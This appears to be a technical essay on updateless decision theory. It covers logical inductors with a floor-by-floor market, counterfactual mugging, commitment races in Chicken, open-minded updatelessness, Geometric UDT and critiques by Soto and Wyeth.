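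Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option guarantees a reward, and a fast program can identify the option and the amount, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that amount. The agent also learns to value a bet on a distant binary digit of pi at half its payout, if no fast method predicts such digits better than chance. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, though they can also settle on many other outcomes. Like the results for policy selection, these guarantees hold only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues write that no theory could say how best to use, for instance, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem.

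In Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, taking only the opaque box guarantees the large prize, so the agent learns to take one box. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the same theorem leads the agent to take both. A hypothesis can simulate the weaker predictor, recommend taking both boxes and promise exactly what they contain. Because this promise is always accurate, the agent's long-run average reward must be at least the average contents of both boxes. The agent loses the dollar in the other box whenever it takes only the opaque one, so it can do this in only a vanishing share of rounds, and the predictor learns to leave the opaque box empty.

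The theory doesn't guarantee updateless behaviour in counterfactual mugging either, because the agent aims for the highest reward in the current round. Suppose Omega uses a new digit in each round, half the digits are even, and the agent can compute each one before it answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, losing 10 dollars is worth 0, getting nothing is worth 1/11, and winning 100 dollars is worth 1. A hypothesis that recommends refusing on even digits can promise 1/11, and following it always yields that reward, so the agent's estimate has to be at least 1/11 in nearly all of those rounds. If the agent always paid, it would win on every odd digit, so its estimate there would have to be 1. Its estimates would then average at least 6/11 while its rewards averaged 1/2, which breaks the first condition. An agent that always pays is therefore not rational in this sense, although it gains 45 dollars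 a round on average.

If the agent instead has to choose between paying and refusing before it can compute the digit, the results of paying look random to it and average 1/2, so the theory guarantees that it learns to do at least that well. But someone has to ask the agent at the right moment, and choosing that moment is the same problem as choosing f.

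## Making early beliefs answer later questions

An agent running UDT1.01 has to consult the estimates of its earlier selves, often about situations they never considered. After 30 binary observations, it could have about two billion questions of the form "how much would this action, in this situation, raise my expected utility?" No early self can write out that many answers, so its beliefs have to be a procedure that takes a question, spends some time on it and returns an estimate.

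Diffractor works with a simpler case, an endless sequence of bits in which every question has the form "is bit number k a 1?" A list of beliefs gives probabilities for only some values of k, while a procedure accepts any k. But a procedure that may run longer on longer questions could include thinking that the early self had not done. A question about bit 145,253,846 gets about 145 million units of time if the time allowed is proportional to k, but only nine if it is proportional to the number of digits in k.

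### Why a standard logical inductor is not enough

On any day, a logical inductor has a limited number of traders, and each can trade on only a limited number of statements. Both limits grow polynomially with the day number, so the inductor cannot keep up with a list of questions that grows exponentially. In the bit sequence, it tends to have decent probabilities for the early bits and for bits at easily described positions, such as 10, 100 and 1,000. Its probabilities for other distant bits may be worthless.

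The agent also cannot simply request the price of one more statement. A trader's order for one statement can depend on the price of any other, and the prices depend on the orders. The inductor therefore has to find a fixed point, a set of prices consistent with the orders they produce. If the market covered infinitely many statements, there would be infinitely many unknown prices, and no program could solve for them in general.

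The traders' budgets are a further problem. The inductor's guarantees depend on each trader having a finite budget, so the market treats money spent on a share as lost until a proof shows that the share pays out. To check that a trader is within its budget, the market has to add up everything the trader has bet, and this sum never ends if the trader may bet on any statement that someone might ask about.

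Universal inductors, an earlier variant, assign probabilities to everything. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that receives no theorems. At every stage it gives a probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits, which can be applied to a particular mathematical theory by conditioning on that theory's theorems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that an agent built this way is updateless about which logical theory it is in, but not about the results of computations. For example, its probabilities come to reflect the digits of pi even without any theorems, because a short program generates those digits. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports that thinking about how universal inductors behave when Omega bets on a digit led to doubts about whether full updatelessness is achievable.

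### A limit on thinking time

Diffractor proposes letting the early self think about each new question, but only for a time proportional to the question's length. The agent needs time to read the question anyway, and with less it could hardly understand what it was deciding. If Omega asks about the trillionth digit of pi, the early self gets about 12 units of time, and if Omega asks about the quadrillionth, which is a thousand times further along, it gets about 15.

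The table applies the rule to Omega's offer, with each digit or number being even, so that Omega asks for 10 dollars.

| Question | Time allowed | What the early self can find out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trillionth digit of pi even? | About 12 units | Nothing useful | Pay |
| Is 206892346 even? | About 9 units | The answer, from the last digit | Refuse |
| Is the billionth digit of pi even, with "billionth" written as a billion strokes? | About a billion units | The answer, by computing the digit | Refuse |

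Known methods need more than a trillion steps to find the trillionth digit, so after 12 units the probability is still close to one half and paying is still worth 45 dollars. The agent defers to the early self, even though the later self may have computed the digit. Someone who knows pi only as 3.14159 should want this, since otherwise learning more digits would make them lose such bargains.

The third case depends on notation. In ordinary notation, a number's written length grows with its logarithm. The early computation in policy selection grows at the same rate if the builder uses the logarithm that Demski gives as an example. In unary notation, a number is written as that many strokes, so at a hundred strokes a second Omega would take about 116 days to ask about the billionth digit, and by then the agent could have worked it out. Known methods take slightly more than proportional time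 to compute a digit as its position increases, so the result depends on how much thinking the rule allows per stroke. Padding a question with extra symbols also gives the agent more time, so whoever chooses the notation partly controls how much the early self can learn.

The rule could also help a powerful agent cooperate with a much weaker one. The weaker agent may be willing to cooperate only if it can see that the powerful agent will decide by short, simple reasoning. If the powerful agent simulates the weaker one in full and finds that it will defect, the powerful agent has no reason to cooperate either, and both do worse. Deferring to an early self with little time to think gives the powerful agent a decision process that the weaker one can follow. Diffractor considers such a limit reasonable on a human scale too. If a problem takes a day to understand, a week seems a fair time to spend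 on the answer, ten seconds seems too little, and a hundred years would defeat the purpose of the limit.

### Whether Omega knew the answer

One reader of Diffractor's series objected that the agent should ask whether Omega really committed before doing the computation, and whether it would have paid. The reader considered the difficulty of the computation irrelevant.

Whether the agent should pay depends on how much it trusts Omega. Suppose that with probability s Omega chose the digit without knowing its value, and that otherwise it looked the digit up first and makes the offer only when the digit is even. Paying is then worth 45s − 10(1 − s) dollars, which is positive only if s is above 2/11, or about 0.18. An agent with less trust than this should refuse even for the trillionth digit, because the limit on thinking time does not protect it from an Omega that already knows the digit.

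Some cases depend only on trust. Suppose Omega draws a number from a hat without looking. If the number is even, Omega asks for 10 dollars. If it is odd, Omega pays 100 dollars to agents who would have paid on an even number. The draw works like a coin toss, so an agent that chooses its policy beforehand should pay on 206892346, even though that number is obviously even. The rule about thinking time is compatible with paying if the agent asks its early self what the policy was worth before the draw, and not just whether the number is even.

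But if Omega was always going to ask about 206892346, its ignorance doesn't help the agent, because an early self that could read the number would know that paying only loses 10 dollars. An early self would still see a good bet if Omega was always going to ask about the trillionth digit. The two cases differ because the digit is harder to compute, so difficulty still matters despite the objection. Difficulty also affects trust, since it is hard to believe an Omega that names a nine-digit number and says it didn't know whether the number was even.

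### Sorting statements into floors

Even with a limit on how long the early self may think, a market of traders still needs a way to produce a price on request. Diffractor first considered giving each trader the statement φ as an input. On day m, the trader would have time that grows as a fixed power of m, plus time proportional to the length of φ, to write an order for it. Traders would no longer have to list their bets in advance, but the infinite fixed-point problem and the endless sum of bets would remain.

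The solution is to arrange the statements like rooms in a hotel with infinitely many floors. Statements of length n go on floor n, so each floor has finitely many. Traders start each day at the bank on the ground floor and work their way up under three rules:

1. An order for a statement on floor n on day m may depend only on prices from floor n or below, and from day m or earlier.
2. On each floor, a trader can spend the money it has carried up that day plus whatever it left on that floor the day before.
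3. A trader leaves some of the remaining money on the floor for the next day and carries the rest up.

When a proof arrives, the bank looks up who holds shares in that statement and pays them on the ground floor the following day.

For example, suppose floor 1 has one statement, A, floor 2 has one statement, B, and a trader starts with 10 dollars.

- **Day 1, floor 1.** At a price of a, the trader offers to buy 8(1 − a) shares of A, and another trader offers to sell 8a shares. The offers balance at a = 0.5. The trader buys 4 shares for 2 dollars, leaves 3 dollars on the floor and carries 5 up.
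- **Day 1, floor 2.** The trader thinks B is likely if A is true, so at a price of b it offers to buy 16(a − b) shares of B. Another trader offers to sell 16b shares. Since a is already fixed at 0.5, the price is b = 0.25. The trader buys 4 shares for 1 dollar and leaves the other 4 dollars there.
- **Day 2, floor 1.** A proof of A has arrived, so its price is 1 and the bank pays the trader 4 dollars. With the 3 dollars from the day before, it has 7. It leaves 2 and carries 5 up.
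- **Day 2, floor 2.** The trader has 5 + 4 = 9 dollars. With a = 1, the same offers for B balance at b = 0.5, and the trader buys 8 more shares for 4 dollars.

The market calculated one price at a time, using only prices it had already found. The news about A raised the price of B, but no order for A could depend on the price of B. The trader also never had to know what it would bet on floor 3, because it could take there only money it had not spent or left on lower floors. Its first 4 shares of B have no value in its budget until someone proves B.

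In the full hotel, finding a price on floor n on day m requires solving one fixed-point problem for each of the n × m combinations of floor and day up to that point. It may also require reconstructing old bets on higher floors to work out what the bank owes, but only for the finitely many statements that already have proofs. The agent can therefore ask on day 1,000 what its beliefs of day 10 imply about a statement that nobody had mentioned by day 10. The market fills in the missing floors using only the traders, prices and proofs of the first ten days.

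### The general structure

Length is only one way to sort statements. In general, the builder chooses a set of batches with a partial order, and a function c that puts each pair of a statement and a day into a batch. An order for φ on day n may depend on the price of ψ on day m if c(φ, n) ≥ c(ψ, m). Diffractor calls this a dependency structure and requires five things of it:

1. Each batch has only finitely many batches below it.
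2. Each batch has another batch above it.
3. Each batch contains at least one statement and only finitely many.
4. If c(φ, n) ≥ c(ψ, m), then n ≥ m.
5. Each day has a lowest batch, which lies below all the others for that day.

Conditions 1 and 3 keep every fixed-point problem finite and limit how many the market must solve to find one price. Condition 2 ensures that spare money can always be passed on. Condition 4 stops traders from using future prices, and condition 5 gives the bank a place to pay out. A trader consists of a trading rule, which writes the orders, and a budgeting rule, which splits the money left in each batch among the batches directly above it. In the hotel, c(φ, m) is the pair (length of φ, m). The batches directly above floor n on day m are floor n + 1 on the same day and floor n on the next day.

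### The running time

The construction makes the calculation finite but not fast. The limit on computing time applies to the traders, while the market has to price all the statements on a floor together, and their number grows exponentially with their length. One trillion has 40 digits in binary, so pricing the trillionth bit of a sequence on day 100 means finding prices for every bit whose position has up to 40 binary digits, on each of 100 days, or about 110 trillion prices.

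Other dependency structures can make pricing much faster. Suppose each bit has its own batch, and an order for a bit may depend only on bits whose numbers match the opening digits of that bit's number. For example, an order for bit 1011 could use the prices of bits 1, 10 and 101. This structure meets all five conditions. If the agent sees one new bit each day, the market can price the trillionth bit on day 100 by calculating fewer than 14,000 prices, including those needed to work out the bank's payments.

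However, traders then have to divide their money among the branches of a tree. A trader that starts with 10 dollars, spends nothing and splits its money evenly at every branch has about two billionths of a cent when it reaches the trillionth bit. Traders also can't compare the prices of bits on separate branches, so the market loses many of the checks that keep its probabilities consistent.

### What else goes wrong

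The rule against looking upward blocks some useful corrections. Suppose a short statement about the agent's present expected utility has a price of 0.40, while longer statements imply that the agent will later estimate it at 0.60 on average. In an ordinary logical inductor, a trader could buy the short statement, sell a matching combination of the longer ones and make a sure profit of 0.20 per share, which would push the prices together. In the hotel, the trader may not use the longer statements' prices when it bets on the short one. The builder can merge the lowest floors to let their statements depend on one another, but only up to some fixed height. Diffractor's argument that an agent would want to switch to UDT1.01 relies on a forbidden bet of this kind, and Diffractor had not found a replacement.

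A trader can also push a statement's price to an extreme with a fraction of a cent if few others are interested in it. With 100 dollars, it could spend a hundredth of a cent on each of a million situations and make the agent's early self think its actions in all of them matter greatly. An agent that believed this could stay bound by bad early commitments, because the total influence would no longer have a limit. Diffractor suggests setting influence by auction. A trader who valued influence at 50 cents in each of a million situations would then have to put down 500,000 dollars and wait until the next day for any refund. How to fit such an auction into the market remains unsolved.

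Money can also be lost if a trader keeps carrying it up the hotel forever. Suppose a trader finds nothing worth buying and leaves 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of what it is carrying on successive floors. All its money is eventually left on one floor or another. If it instead leaves 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the money is never left on any floor, and the bank has to treat that half as lost. No program can always determine from a trader's rule whether money will be lost this way.

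Avoiding the loss has its own drawback. A trader that starts with 10 dollars and follows the first pattern carries less than a cent past floor 1,000. A more patient trader could reach higher floors with more money and set absurd prices there. A trader that takes large sums very far up can correct such prices, but it may then wait a very long time to get its money back. For example, if a trader that bets on day m doesn't get its money back until day 2^m, it bets on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and then not again until a day whose number has almost 20,000 digits.

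Diffractor is nearly certain that, in the long run, the market can keep prices sensible on typical days for statements whose length is up to any fixed multiple of the day number. The length limit may also be able to grow as any fixed power of the day number. Beyond that, early beliefs about very long questions will be unreliable. Diffractor concludes that the influence of earlier selves has to shrink fast enough for a much later self to ignore its earliest selves and consult a more recent one.

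### Letting the early self choose what counts

*Martín Soto CV* lists a different attempt at the problem, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a 2023 technical report Soto wrote with Abram Demski and Alex Appel. The report came out of a summer research fellowship, which Nora and Dusan review in *Retrospective*. They describe the aim as finding an algorithm with certain informally stated properties and working out which of those properties conflict. One of the properties, Soto later explained, is that the agent should never need to bind itself.

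In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto explains that the early self can use its beliefs to decide in advance whether a later action should depend on a later piece of information. The early self then doesn't need an opinion about every digit of pi. It could let later selves use the digits they have computed to check an engineering calculation, but not to decide whether to give Omega the money it asks for.

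According to Nora and Dusan, the resulting algorithm has many of the desired properties but lacks some important ones. Soto traces the difficulty to the markets that he and Demski used to evaluate policies. Any change in such a market's prices amounts to updating on something, so the agent can only choose what to update on. When the agent ignores a piece of information, it also loses the market's guarantee that it will eventually learn from that information. For example, the early self might rule that digits of pi must not affect payments to Omega. If Omega turns out to look up each digit first and ask for payment only when the digit is even, the agent loses 10 dollars every time, with no guarantee that it will ever stop.

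Soto argues that no single rule for admitting information works for every set of prior beliefs an agent might have. This counts against treating Diffractor's time limit as a complete answer, since the limit depends only on the length of the question. An opponent's announcement that it will accept no less than 8 dollars out of 10 takes very little time to read, so the agent may consider it under the limit. But an agent known to give in to such announcements gives its opponents a reason to make them.

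## Deciding which later information may change the policy

An agent that gives in to announced demands will face more of them, but ignoring every announcement will sometimes lead it into a conflict it could have avoided. The game of Chicken illustrates this choice. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either dares (drives straight on) or swerves. Suppose the agent gets 0 if it dares and the other swerves, −1 if it swerves and the other dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. The agent sees the other driver's move before making its own. It can do the opposite, or it can dare whatever it sees.

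| Opponent | Agent does the opposite | Agent always dares |
|---|---|---|
| Always dares | −1 | −10 |
| Always swerves | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts the agent's policy and plays the best reply | −1 | 0 |

An agent that uses the opponent's move scores 9 higher against a stubborn driver than one that always dares. It scores 1 lower against a predictor, because a predictor that expects the agent to give way will dare. Always daring is therefore better if there are more than nine predictors for every stubborn driver. The agent can't tell from the move which opponent it faces, since a stubborn driver and a predictor that expects it to give way both dare.

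### Why no rule suits every prior

Soto objects to letting the agent learn everything first and then decide which facts to use. That decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned, so an opponent could influence it through any of those facts. If the agent instead decides beforehand, it has to rely on its prior, which may be badly wrong.

For example, suppose the agent thinks that 5 per cent of opponents are stubborn and the rest are predictors. Always daring is then worth −0.5. The agent could instead study each opponent for an hour, swerve if the opponent is stubborn, and otherwise dare. If the study is always right, this is worth −0.05. But predictors have a reason to pass for stubborn drivers. If they succeed with probability u, studying is worth −0.05 − 0.95u, which is worse than always daring if u is above about 0.47. The agent therefore needs an estimate of u before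 it starts. It could investigate u too, but predictors that can fake stubbornness may also be able to fake the evidence about how often they do so.

In practice, an agent can't list in advance every use it might have for a fact, because it can't foresee most of the situations it will meet, or even most of the facts it might learn. If it could, the difficulty would disappear. For example, if the only use for the trillionth digit of pi were to answer a quiz question, the agent could commit to computing the digit for the quiz and ignoring it when Omega calls.

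Two agents that both decide early can do very badly. If each thinks that only 5 per cent of opponents are stubborn, both will always dare, and both get −10. Each made the best choice by its own prior but would have chosen differently had it known how the other was reasoning. Each committed before looking into the other's reasoning because looking might have led it to give way. Researchers call this a commitment race.

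### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless someone specifically punishes it for knowing something. On this view, an updateless agent can learn freely because it reacts to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning can't bring it into conflict with that earlier self or with its counterparts in other branches.

Soto agreed, and called the talk of agents being afraid to learn a caricature. His concern is that the earlier self still has to choose which facts the later action will depend on. In Chicken, the agent can watch the other driver freely, but its earlier self must still decide whether to swerve on seeing the other driver dare, and the answer changes when the share of stubborn drivers passes one in ten. Agents with different priors will give different answers, and some pairs of answers lead to a crash.

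One reader suggested a compromise. The agent first offers to toss a coin to decide who dares, which is worth −0.5 to each driver if their payoffs are the same. If the other driver has already committed to daring, the agent still dares 6 per cent of the time. The committed driver averages −0.6, which is worse than accepting the coin toss. Carrying out this threat lowers the agent's payoff by an average of 0.54 each time it meets a driver who dares regardless, and the threat deters only drivers who consider it when deciding whether to commit. Soto also pointed out that an opponent with a different idea of fairness might punish the agent in return.

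Greater intelligence may not solve the coordination problem. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find some way to coordinate, but Soto compares the task to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get easier as one improves, because better players are also better at finding ways to take a little more. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't guarantee coordination, though agents may still achieve it.

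### Using computations but not observations

A simple rule is that the agent may change its policy because of what it computes, but not because of what it observes. As in UDT1.1, the agent chooses a single policy that covers every observation it might make, but it judges policies by its latest mathematical beliefs. It therefore has to search for a policy again whenever its calculations change those beliefs, but it doesn't have to work out what an earlier self with less computing power would have thought.

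This rule never discourages the agent from thinking. The agent still pays in counterfactual mugging with a coin, and it corrects its mathematical mistakes. But when a digit of pi replaces the coin, the agent refuses to pay once it has computed the digit. The reader who proposed the rule accepts this loss, expecting such offers to be rare, and adds that the agent could sometimes avoid it by committing in advance, for instance by building another agent to act for it. But the agent would have to decide on that commitment before computing the digit, so its early beliefs would matter again.

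Soto doubts that anyone can draw the line sharply. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no clean boundary separates statements that are true by meaning alone from those that depend on how the world is. The rule's defender replied that the boundary only has to separate what the agent senses from what it calculates. That boundary is clear enough to program, but an agent using it can treat the same fact in two ways. It pays Omega if it reads the digit from a screen, which counts as an observation, but refuses if it works out the digit itself.

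The rule also leaves the agent open to exploitation in Chicken. If the agent has the other driver's program, it can calculate that the other driver will dare. The rule lets it use this result, so it swerves, and a driver that predicts this will dare. Soto himself worries that the rule is safe only if other agents also refrain from exploiting what they can calculate, and he thinks it unlikely that all of them would.

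### Adding layers of delegation

In policy selection, a briefly run logical inductor chooses how to use the conclusions of a longer run. An even shorter run could in turn choose how to use the brief run's conclusions. If the agent has time for a million steps and each run gets the square root of the next run's time, the three runs take about 32, 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps. If each instead gets the base-2 logarithm of the next run's time, they take about 4, 20 and 1,000,000 steps.

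The extra layer adds very little running time, though its beliefs have to cover rules for choosing rules. It can help if the 32-step beliefs are good enough to identify something that the 1,000-step beliefs should ignore. Soto agreed that more layers could help in particular cases, and he and Demski used some in their own work. But the first layer now has the least informed beliefs, and nothing above it checks its choice. Four steps may be too few for it to recognise a game of Chicken.

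Soto thinks real agents resemble a version in which the small reasoner also learns, but much more slowly than the large one. If the small reasoner recommends paying Omega, the large one keeps paying for a long time, but the recommendation can eventually change. He suspects that any problem this arrangement fails to solve can't be solved. The agent loses some bargains when the small reasoner changes its mind, and it follows any bad advice until then.

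A reader described the gain from such arrangements in terms of the order of steps. The large reasoner may already know what the opponent will do, provided it chooses how to react without using that knowledge and only then applies its choice.

### Choosing what to ignore or forget

An agent can commit to using all later information, none of it, or only some of it. Soto described these commitments as a lattice in February 2024. Each commitment is a set of facts to ignore, so an agent that might learn three facts has eight possible commitments, from ignoring none to ignoring all three. With 30 facts, there are about 1.07 billion. Some commitments can't be ranked against each other. For example, an agent that ignores only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the second.

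An agent can't go through such a list, and it hasn't thought of most of the facts it might learn, so it has to choose a filter, a program that accepts or rejects each fact as it arrives. A simple filter might reject any message that contains the word "dare". The agent can predict what this filter will do, but an opponent can evade it by announcing that it will "drive straight on". At the other extreme, the filter could be a copy of the agent's whole reasoning, which examines each fact and decides whether to pass it on. This takes as much computation as the reasoning it copies, and the copy's decision depends on the facts it examines, so opponents can manipulate it.

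The lattice defines the options precisely but does not show which is best. Soto concluded that refining it further would not help much, and that studying which kinds of information are dangerous in practice would be more useful. For instance, an agent might notice that facts about engineering are nearly always safe to use. Such patterns would help only an agent whose early beliefs let it look for them.

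Another proposal frames the question as how much the agent should forget before it picks a policy. UDT picks its policy from a position of maximal ignorance, but an agent that knows too little can't compute a good policy or even write one down. In Chicken, the agent might know the other driver's move, how common stubborn drivers are, and how bad a crash would be. If it forgets only the move, it can work out whether always daring is the better policy. If it also forgets how common stubborn drivers are, it has to guess, and if it forgets how bad a crash would be as well, it has no information left to calculate with.

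On this proposal, an agent that forgets something is in effect consulting another agent that never knew it. The agent has to choose which more ignorant agent to follow, then compute what that adviser would recommend. All versions of the agent that follow the same adviser coordinate, just as the heads and tails versions do when both follow the agent as it was before the toss. The agent has to choose based on what kind of agent the adviser is. If it looks at the advice first, it will follow only the advice it likes, and the coordination is lost. The method also fails if the adviser has forgotten so much that it no longer has recognisable preferences.

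### Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

An early commitment may be bad because the agent had never thought of some possibility, which is different from thinking of it and giving it a low probability. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, July 2023) proposes a rule for this case. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have started with if it had known of that possibility. It then follows whichever policy consistent with its past actions looks best under that prior.

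Their example is a game of Chicken with the payoffs used above. Alice is certain that her opponent is a predictor, so she plans always to dare. Then she sees the opponent dare and realizes that it might be "crazy", meaning it dares whatever her policy is. Let c be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to a crazy opponent. Always daring is worth −10c, and swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1, so she swerves if c is above 1/10. If she divides the probability equally between the two types, c is 1/2 and always daring is worth −5.

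Unlike in ordinary updating, the observation matters here only because it brought a new possibility to Alice's mind. If she decides that c should have been 0.05, she still dares, although she has just seen the opponent dare and will probably crash. She accepts that risk because the same policy makes predictors swerve.

An open-minded agent can repair a prior that left something out. A "closed-minded" agent sticks to its plan, so it can't make this repair and may even find the plan impossible to follow, as when a board game player discovers mid-game that the rules forbid a planned move. But the open-minded agent has to search for a policy again each time it thinks of something new.

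It also needs a method for setting the new prior. One method, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities. If two hypotheses had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a third now gets 0.5, the first two fall to 0.3 and 0.2. Philosophers have objected that a new possibility can itself be evidence about which of the old ones is more likely. The method also doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of prior open, including priors over mathematical statements.

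An opponent can exploit open-mindedness. If a predictor foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy opponents, it dares to make her think of them. She then gets −1 from that predictor, whereas a closed-minded Alice would get 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that keeps the old policy whenever revising it would allow this exploitation. When c is one half, that version always dares, and its expected utility is −5. They show that in general no agent can both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best under its revised prior, and they prefer the exploitable version.

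One commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that the commitment race starts again. Agents could commit to strange strategies so that others become aware of them, revise their priors and give way. The reply was that an agent aware of crazy opponents from the beginning would also have swerved, so the agent is no worse off than if it had known everything at the start. This seems right as long as the revised prior is sound, but an opponent can choose which possibilities to bring to the agent's attention. It might make Alice think of crazy drivers but not of how many drivers only pretend to be crazy, and her new value of c would then be too high.

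### Demski's defence of open-minded updatelessness

Demski defended the idea in August 2024 with a broader argument that UDT can fail to learn. An updateless agent will pay Omega every week forever because of a single coin toss, since its prior never changes. It may also make the opposite mistake and refuse to pay. Suppose its prior includes a world of lizards who reward anyone who would act like an ordinary updating agent on Earth. If the lizards' world has a probability of one in a thousand and the reward is 45,000 dollars, refusing Omega is worth 45 dollars and paying is worth slightly less. The agent therefore refuses, however much experience it gains on Earth. An updating agent would stop considering the lizards as soon as it saw that it was on Earth.

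Some readers replied that a broad prior would also contain worlds that reward the opposite behaviour. Demski agreed that the original statement was too strong, but thought it unlikely that all such worlds would cancel out exactly.

As one remedy, Demski considered judging policies at step t by the prior updated on the first f(t) observations, where f grows slowly but without limit. The rule resembles the one in policy selection, with observations in place of an inductor's steps. If f is the base-2 logarithm, a coin toss that the agent saw at step 20 starts to affect its choice of policy at step 1,048,576. Until then the agent pays Omega, and afterwards it refuses. Demski offered this condition to show what UDT lacks and did not insist that rationality requires it. The agent must keep its old observations and recompute its policy as f(t) rises. It also loses any bargain that requires it to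 keep paying for longer than f allows.

Another remedy keeps UDT but restricts the prior so that unreached branches have limited influence. Strong local affineness is one such restriction. Demski imagines a critic who objects that no such limit may exist in reality, in which case the agent would be deluding itself.

The critic also argues that an agent which departs from UDT at all will want to rewrite itself to be more updateless. Demski replied that no theorem at the time showed that UDT itself would not rewrite its own rules. Demski and colleagues sketched such results in March 2025, but they depend on strong assumptions. A commenter had already described a case in which they might fail. A person's choice about how to program an AI system is probably correlated with other people's choices, while the system's own choice a thousand years later may be correlated with those of other AI systems.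 Programming an action in advance could therefore have different consequences from leaving the system to choose it later.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's first concrete proposal was *Geometric UDT*, published in November 2025. It starts with an AI that has to find out whether people value puppies or rainbows, when both possibilities are equally likely. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies. The wrong choice is worth 0. A few seconds of observation settle the question, so the best policy is to look first and then make what people value, which is worth 95 on average.

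The answer changes if each set of values also applies to worlds where people value something else, so that someone who values puppies wants puppies even in the world where people value rainbows. Looking first is still worth 95, but always making rainbows is now worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100. So an agent using UDT makes rainbows even after seeing that people value puppies.

Geometric UDT divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it picks the policy π that maximises the product of the gains over this default:

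Π [EU_i(π) − EU_i(default)], multiplied over every hypothesis i,

where EU_i is expected utility according to hypothesis i. The policy must not leave any hypothesis worse off, since two losses would multiply to a positive number. In the example, the default gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Any change that makes more rainbows takes away puppies, so no policy improves on the default for both. The agent can therefore look first and make what people value.

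The agent has to compute the updating policy and then search for improvements, which adds to the computation UDT requires. But whichever hypothesis turns out to be true, the agent does at least as well under it as an agent that updates would. The result also depends on how someone divides the prior into hypotheses, and that choice in effect determines which information the agent will use. If a single hypothesis covers both sides of Omega's coin, paying gains 45 dollars under that hypothesis, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying only does harm under tails, so the agent refuses.

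The method can also fail when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences. No change can then benefit both, so the product is never above zero and the agent can't tell a useful improvement from the default. A reader also objected that if people's values really do apply to every world, making rainbows is the right answer. Demski replied that the two hypotheses describe uncertainty about values people already have, and that a method that protects the true values is better by those values, whichever they are. They disagree about whether to maximise the average or guarantee something to each possibility.

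### Wyeth's critique

Wyeth is more sceptical of updatelessness in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. The usual arguments for probability and expected utility are arguments for consistency, since an agent with inconsistent beliefs can accept bets that are certain to lose money. Wyeth accepts these arguments where the agent can correct its mistakes. Ordinary Bayesian agents with different but reasonable priors tend to reach agreement as evidence comes in. UDT also requires an agent to stay consistent with its earliest self, which removes this protection against a poor prior.

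Wyeth also asks how far back the agent should go. If other agents might have read its code before deciding whether to create it, UDT seems to require the commitments it would have made before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. A later starting point, such as shortly after the agent's creation, avoids this, but then the agent could make its commitments at that moment. Wyeth explains that it doesn't because it can't think through every possible commitment at once, so UDT is really a theory about limited computing power.

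Wyeth considers an alternative agent that starts with evidential decision theory and uses everything it currently knows to choose its future policy. LessWrong contributors call the result "Son of EDT". The agent has to compute only the commitments it can already see a use for, and it can use all the mathematics it has already worked out. In Chicken, it could learn how common stubborn drivers are before deciding whether always to dare. It handles a prediction problem well if it anticipated the problem, but if it first hears of Omega after the coin has fallen tails, it refuses to pay. If it can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, it may also fix its policy while it still knows almost nothing, which is the fault Wyeth finds in UDT. A designer could delay the agent's ability to rewrite itself or supply a prior that makes early commitments look unattractive, but Wyeth doesn't know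 how to construct such a prior. Repeated rewriting might also leave the agent with a policy that nobody can understand.

This approach treats choosing a policy and choosing an action as separate questions, and applies UDT to the first and ordinary decision theories to the second. Demski argues against that division in *Coherent Care*. In one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor fills the large box only for agents that would leave the small one even if they saw the large one empty. Judged as an action, leaving the small box when the large one is visibly empty gives up money for nothing. But an agent with that policy finds the large box full.
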